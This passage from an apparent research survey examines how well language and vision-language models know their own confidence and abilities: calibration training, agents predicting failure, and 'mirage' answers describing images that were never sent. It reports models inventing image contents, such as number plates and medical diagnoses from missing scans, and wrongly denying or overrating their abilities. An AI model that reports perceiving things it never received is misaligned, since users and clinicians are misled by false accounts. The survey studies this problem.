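| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
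| Reward for honest confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward hardly affected accuracy on the familiar questions (62.1 per cent, compared with 63.0 for ordinary training). The ability to rank answers carried over almost completely to new kinds of question, but much of the improvement in calibration did not. This makes sense if a model learns to recognise weak answers without learning how hard each new subject is. It could then put its answers in roughly the right order while setting all its estimates too high.

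Other methods teach the model from examples. Before such training, stated confidence tends to cluster on a few values, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, and it separates right from wrong answers less well than the model's token probabilities do. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tried to train a model to put more of this internal information into words. They had the model answer each question several times and measured how often the answers agreed. For example, if seven in ten agreed, and answers with that much agreement were right half the time, the model learned to state a confidence of about 50 per cent.

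This training lowered GPT-4.1 mini's ECE by 0.57 and raised its AUROC by 0.17 on new questions from the subjects it covered. Across medicine, law and common misconceptions, which it did not cover, ECE fell by only 0.03 and AUROC rose by only 0.05. ECE on misconceptions rose from 0.10 to 0.18.

Learning to state its confidence in one answer also didn't make a model better at saying which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and training on the comparisons didn't improve its stated confidence. Training on both tasks together improved stated confidence on new subjects more than training on stated confidence alone. It also made GPT-4.1 mini better at the comparisons, but Llama 3.1 70B worse. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that a model learns the two tasks separately instead of drawing on one general sense of uncertainty. *ConfTuner* (2025) reports better transfer to new datasets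 and to other ways of expressing confidence, which may be a smaller step than comparing two questions.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) applied a similar reward to longer tasks. A version of Qwen2.5-7B carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation and at each step estimated its chance of eventual success. Training lowered its ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward.

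Much of this came from the model learning to expect failure. It succeeded in about 20 per cent of attempts, and because failed attempts last longer, only 5.7 per cent of all steps came from successful ones. Its average estimate fell from 48 per cent to between 8 and 16 per cent. But the AUROC over the first three steps also rose, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, so the model had also become better at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail.

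This score combines a model's ability to recognise which tasks are hard for it with its ability to recognise which of several attempts at the same task is going well. Hathidara then separated the two and found that training improved only the first. In a test without random sampling, the model's estimate before training was exactly 50 per cent at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, it could identify some of the hard tasks at that step. That is enough to decide which tasks to give the model, but of little use for deciding when to stop an attempt that has gone wrong.

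In a second simulation, the model learned to tell attempts apart in the first few steps, but only after Hathidara trained it there as well. This shows that the method works in more than one setting, but not that a model trained in one could predict its failures in the other.

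## What models say about their own sight and hearing

Someone who asks an assistant "Can you see images?" may want to know whether the model has an image encoder, whether the app accepts uploads, or whether a picture arrived with the message. The answers can differ, since even a model with excellent vision receives no image if the upload fails. A correct "yes" also doesn't show how well the model sees.

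### Twenty sketches

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, had people and models play the same game, in which each player guessed what 25 quick sketches by one artist showed. The first five were for practice, and players got the right answers afterwards. Players then predicted how many of the other 20 they would get right, guessed those without feedback, and estimated their scores. The study included 164 people, and ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each played 30 times in mid-2024.

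| Sketches out of 20 | Predicted | Actually right | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

Gemini named fewer than one sketch per game on average, but after playing it raised its estimate of its score from 10 to more than 14. ChatGPT did as well at the game as people did, and its predictions beforehand were more accurate, off by an average of 1.5 sketches compared with 3.0 for people. After playing, people's estimates became more accurate, while ChatGPT's became less accurate.

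Both models were better at judging single guesses. The AUROC was 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini, though Gemini's figure is based on only about 28 right answers out of 600. ChatGPT's confidence in each word had a correlation of 0.88 with people's, so it may have been recognising which sketches are hard for everybody.

Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from the experience of struggling with a sketch, which models don't have. But in a written trivia game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted it would get 14.1 of 22 answers right, got 16.2, and afterwards estimated 15.1, which was closer. Gemini got 9.8 right and raised its estimate from 14.8 to 16.5. Gemini's overestimates are therefore not limited to pictures, and not every model shares the problem.

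### Pictures that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them to models with no picture attached. They counted a reply as a *mirage* if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed any doubt. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reported a Texas number plate. When asked to identify an object in the sky, one model answered Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon, each with suitable details such as rings or a polar ice cap.

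A common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models. The count slightly overstates how often models describe a picture, because it would include a bare answer of "Spanish" to a question about a newspaper's language. Most of the published examples do describe a picture, though.

In a further test, Gemini 3 Pro had to make a diagnosis from a missing scan or photograph, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model diagnosed disease more often overall, including heart attacks and skin cancer. The prompt had misled the model by stating that an image was attached. The same could happen after a failed upload if the software still reported an attachment.

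Asadi and colleagues also gave models standard image tests without the images. Across six tests, four leading models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their normal scores. But the prompts for the multiple-choice tests required the model to pick an option, so picking one was not in itself a claim to have seen something. Lucky guesses also raise the share kept. On MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0 per cent with images and 47.9 without, so it kept 63 per cent of its score. Guessing would score 25 per cent on average, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share kept to 45 per cent.

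The researchers then removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of each test was left:

| | With images | Without images | With images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.1, medical images | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
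| Gemini 3 Pro, medical images | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.1, microscope images | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, microscope images | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |

Asadi and colleagues report that in every case the models' score without images was higher than the number of points they gained when given the images. Their own results for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this on the medical and microscope tests, where the images added 39.9 and 36.7 points.

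The last column shows that the models do use pictures. GPT-5.1 got none of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions right without the image and two-thirds of them right with it. The microscope result looks like a failure to use the images, since 15.4 per cent is below the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options. The score is probably that low because removing the questions a model can guess leaves those whose wording points to a wrong answer.

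### How a question produces a picture

A model can do well on questions about images without seeing them. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion weights, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading multimodal models they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It must have relied on the wording, how common each condition is and regularities in how the questions were written.

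A good guess becomes a false report because of what the model has practised. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces mirages to training in which the image is never missing. Faced with a missing one, the model answers as if it had filled in the picture from the question. In simplified form, the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is then

$$p(a\mid q,\text{no image})\approx\sum_x p(x\mid q)\,p(a\mid x,q)$$

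where $x$ runs over the pictures that usually come with that question. Suppose 40 per cent of the training pictures with the question "Which object is this?" showed Mars, 35 per cent Saturn and 25 per cent the Moon. Without a picture, the model would answer "Mars" about 40 per cent of the time. Having written "Mars", it would continue with a reddish surface and a polar cap, because that is how descriptions of Mars go on. "There is no picture here" would be very unlikely, since no training answer ever contained it.

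A model can also ignore a picture it has received, as Kimi K2.5 sometimes did. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for this by comparing each answer with a blind control.

Asadi and colleagues think models do more than guess when they answer questions about a missing image. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests. They infer that the model works in two ways, and that when it behaves as if a picture exists, it can use associations that it doesn't use when guessing openly. But the instruction may just have made the model more cautious, and the researchers did not examine its internals. Either way, testers who tell a model that the picture is missing will underestimate how many questions it can answer without one.

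*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reduces mirages by training models to refuse when an image is blank or wrong. Across ten models, the mirage rate fell from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent. Blank images no longer caused any mirages, and most of the remaining ones came from wrong images of the right type, such as another patient's scan. The training also made models refuse some valid images.

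### Denying what they can do

Those refusals are false denials, and even a low rate of them can matter because failed uploads are rare. If 1 per cent of uploads fail and a model reports every failure but also rejects 5 per cent of the good uploads, about five out of six of its failure reports would be wrong.

Models can also underrate their vision without denying that they have it. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, showed 33 models two examples of each kind of visual task, such as counting or reading charts, and asked how many of 100 new questions they would get right. Open models predicted 84 per cent on average and scored 72. Two of the strongest commercial models underestimated their scores, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18. Much of their training text about AI vision presumably describes older, weaker models,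 which could explain the low predictions, but Kim and Moon didn't test this.

In *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models that take images, sound and motion data often perceive something correctly but leave it out of their answers. The problem grew with the number of modalities. Models could use this information more easily when they wrote down what they perceived before answering. A wrong answer about a recording therefore doesn't prove that the model couldn't hear it, and an assistant would be mistaken to conclude from such failures that it can't hear.

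Existing tests of self-knowledge are poorly suited to catching false denials. The best known is the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024). *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reuses some of its questions to test 18 newer models on what they could and couldn't do. In one question, the model has to choose whether replying thoughtfully to messages or relying on charm and beauty is a more workable way for it to persuade somebody. On average, the models scored about 62 per cent above chance on these questions.

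A model can answer that question from the general fact that AI systems have no bodies, without any knowledge specific to itself. The same approach could lead a model to deny an ability it has. "AI systems can't hear" was a safe rule for the chatbots of 2022, but a model with an audio encoder would be wrong to follow it. A better test would include abilities that some models have and others lack, and score each model's answers against what it can do.

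### Confidence in what they saw or heard

In Kim and Moon's test, GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average score of 86 per cent and got 87, but it predicted its lowest score for finding small details in large images, where it got 94. For pairs of tasks, the open models' predictions were right about which was harder 52 per cent of the time. Predictions based on the other models' average scores were right 94 per cent of the time, so a developer would learn far more from those scores than from asking the model.

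The models also wrongly predicted how difficult images would affect their accuracy. Of 27 open models, 22 predicted that they would count 21 to 50 objects about as accurately as one to three. Most predicted too large a drop in accuracy for blurred pictures, often to zero, although they could still guess the answers to multiple-choice questions.

The models had better information about their abilities than they reported. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind and recorded the probability it assigned to its own answers. To test whether a measure captured strengths and weaknesses particular to one model, they removed what the other models' results would predict. After this adjustment, the correlation with actual accuracy was 0.26 for the answer probabilities and 0.12 for the stated predictions. Confidence ratings requested right after each answer reached 0.13. For GPT-6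 Luna, the gap was wider, at 0.46 against −0.03. Song and colleagues found a similar gap for grammar.

Models are also poor at judging what a missing picture would add. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, gave ten models either a film's poster or its plot summary and asked for its genres. Each model also predicted which genres it would choose with both, and stated whether the input it had was enough. When given both, the models changed their answers for a median of 70.1 per cent of films, but they had predicted a change for no more than about 10 per cent.

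The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a model may expect its answer to change without knowing what the new answer will be. Suppose it answers "comedy" from the poster and thinks that, after reading the plot summary, it would answer comedy 40 per cent of the time, drama 35 and romance 25. A change is more likely than not, but "comedy" is still its best single prediction. Adding a single genre also counted as a change. Asking models whether they have enough information avoids the first problem, but they still often said they did when the missing input then changed their answer.

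Whether a model says that an image is unusable can depend on the kind of damage. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) took pictures that Google's medical model MedGemma had judged correctly and degraded them to a set breaking point. With blurred photographs of the retina, the model still gave an answer in 16 per cent of cases and otherwise replied that it didn't know. With noisy retinal photographs, it answered in 65 per cent of cases, and more than half of those answers were wrong. With photographs of skin, it almost never declined to answer.

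*VL-Calibration* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to state their confidence in what they saw separately from their confidence in their reasoning, because expectations from language can hide doubt about an image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that this method lowers the expected calibration error, but that the stated confidence follows the model's actual work no more closely than before. Vision was the weakest part in both sizes of Qwen3-VL tested. Earlier, *MM-SAP* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found that models had only a limited sense of what they could and couldn't perceive in a picture.

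The figures for sound come from models' internal probabilities, not from what the models say. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech transcription system. In heavy noise, 10 to 20 per cent of its tokens were wrong despite being given a probability above 0.7. Rescaling the suspect probabilities cut the calibration error by 58 per cent. *Semantic-Aware Confidence Calibration for Automated Audio Captioning* (2025) describes a captioning model whose usual method gave every caption a confidence of 1.0. An added component trained to estimate confidence gave an average of 0.64. An assistant built on such models could use these numbers to warn that it may have misheard, but its answers would not necessarily reflect them.

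### Where the answers come from

A model may say "I can't see images" for several reasons, only one of which involves checking its input. The first is old text in its training data. *Taken out of context* (2023) points out that training data will include writing by other language models and records of people testing what such models know about themselves. Disclaimers from text-only chatbots were true of those chatbots, but a newer model may repeat them about itself.

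Developers' instructions are another possible cause. An app can place hidden text before the conversation that lists what the assistant can do, and the list may not match the model's abilities. Asadi and colleagues found that models noticed missing pictures more often in the companies' own chat apps than when software called them directly, and suspected that the apps had safeguards. When the words "Number of attachments: 1" were added without a picture, mirages became about as common in the apps as in direct calls.

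Developers may also fine-tune a model on descriptions of the product. Kim and Moon's work shows how easily this could make a model's claims about its abilities inaccurate. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on its own past results to predict its accuracy, and on new kinds of task it then overestimated its accuracy by only 2.3 points on average. When they trained it on a weaker model's results instead, it underestimated its accuracy by 7.5 points, although its vision had not become worse.

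An experiment could separate these causes by varying them independently. Researchers would fine-tune two copies of one open vision-language model, one on written answers saying that it can see and the other on answers saying that it only handles text. They would run each copy with its image encoder connected and disconnected, with opening instructions that tell it that it can see, tell it that it can't, or don't mention vision, and with and without a picture attached, which makes 24 combinations. The picture would show a random four-digit number, which the model couldn't know from text.

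In each case, the researchers would ask the model whether it can see images, whether an image is attached, and what number the image shows. If the first answer changes with the fine-tuning but not with the encoder, it comes from the learned description. If it changes with the opening instructions, it comes from the instructions. If the model denies having vision but then reads the number correctly, its denial was false. If it reports a number when no image is attached, it has invented the number. The strongest evidence of self-knowledge would be answers that match the encoder and the picture even when the fine-tuning and the instructions both indicate the opposite.

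Testing the influence of old disclaimers would take more work, because fine-tuning can't remove them from a model's pretraining data. Researchers would need to pretrain two small models, one on ordinary text and one on the same text without chatbots' statements about themselves, and give both the same encoder and image training. The same design would work for hearing, with a recording of someone reading the number aloud.
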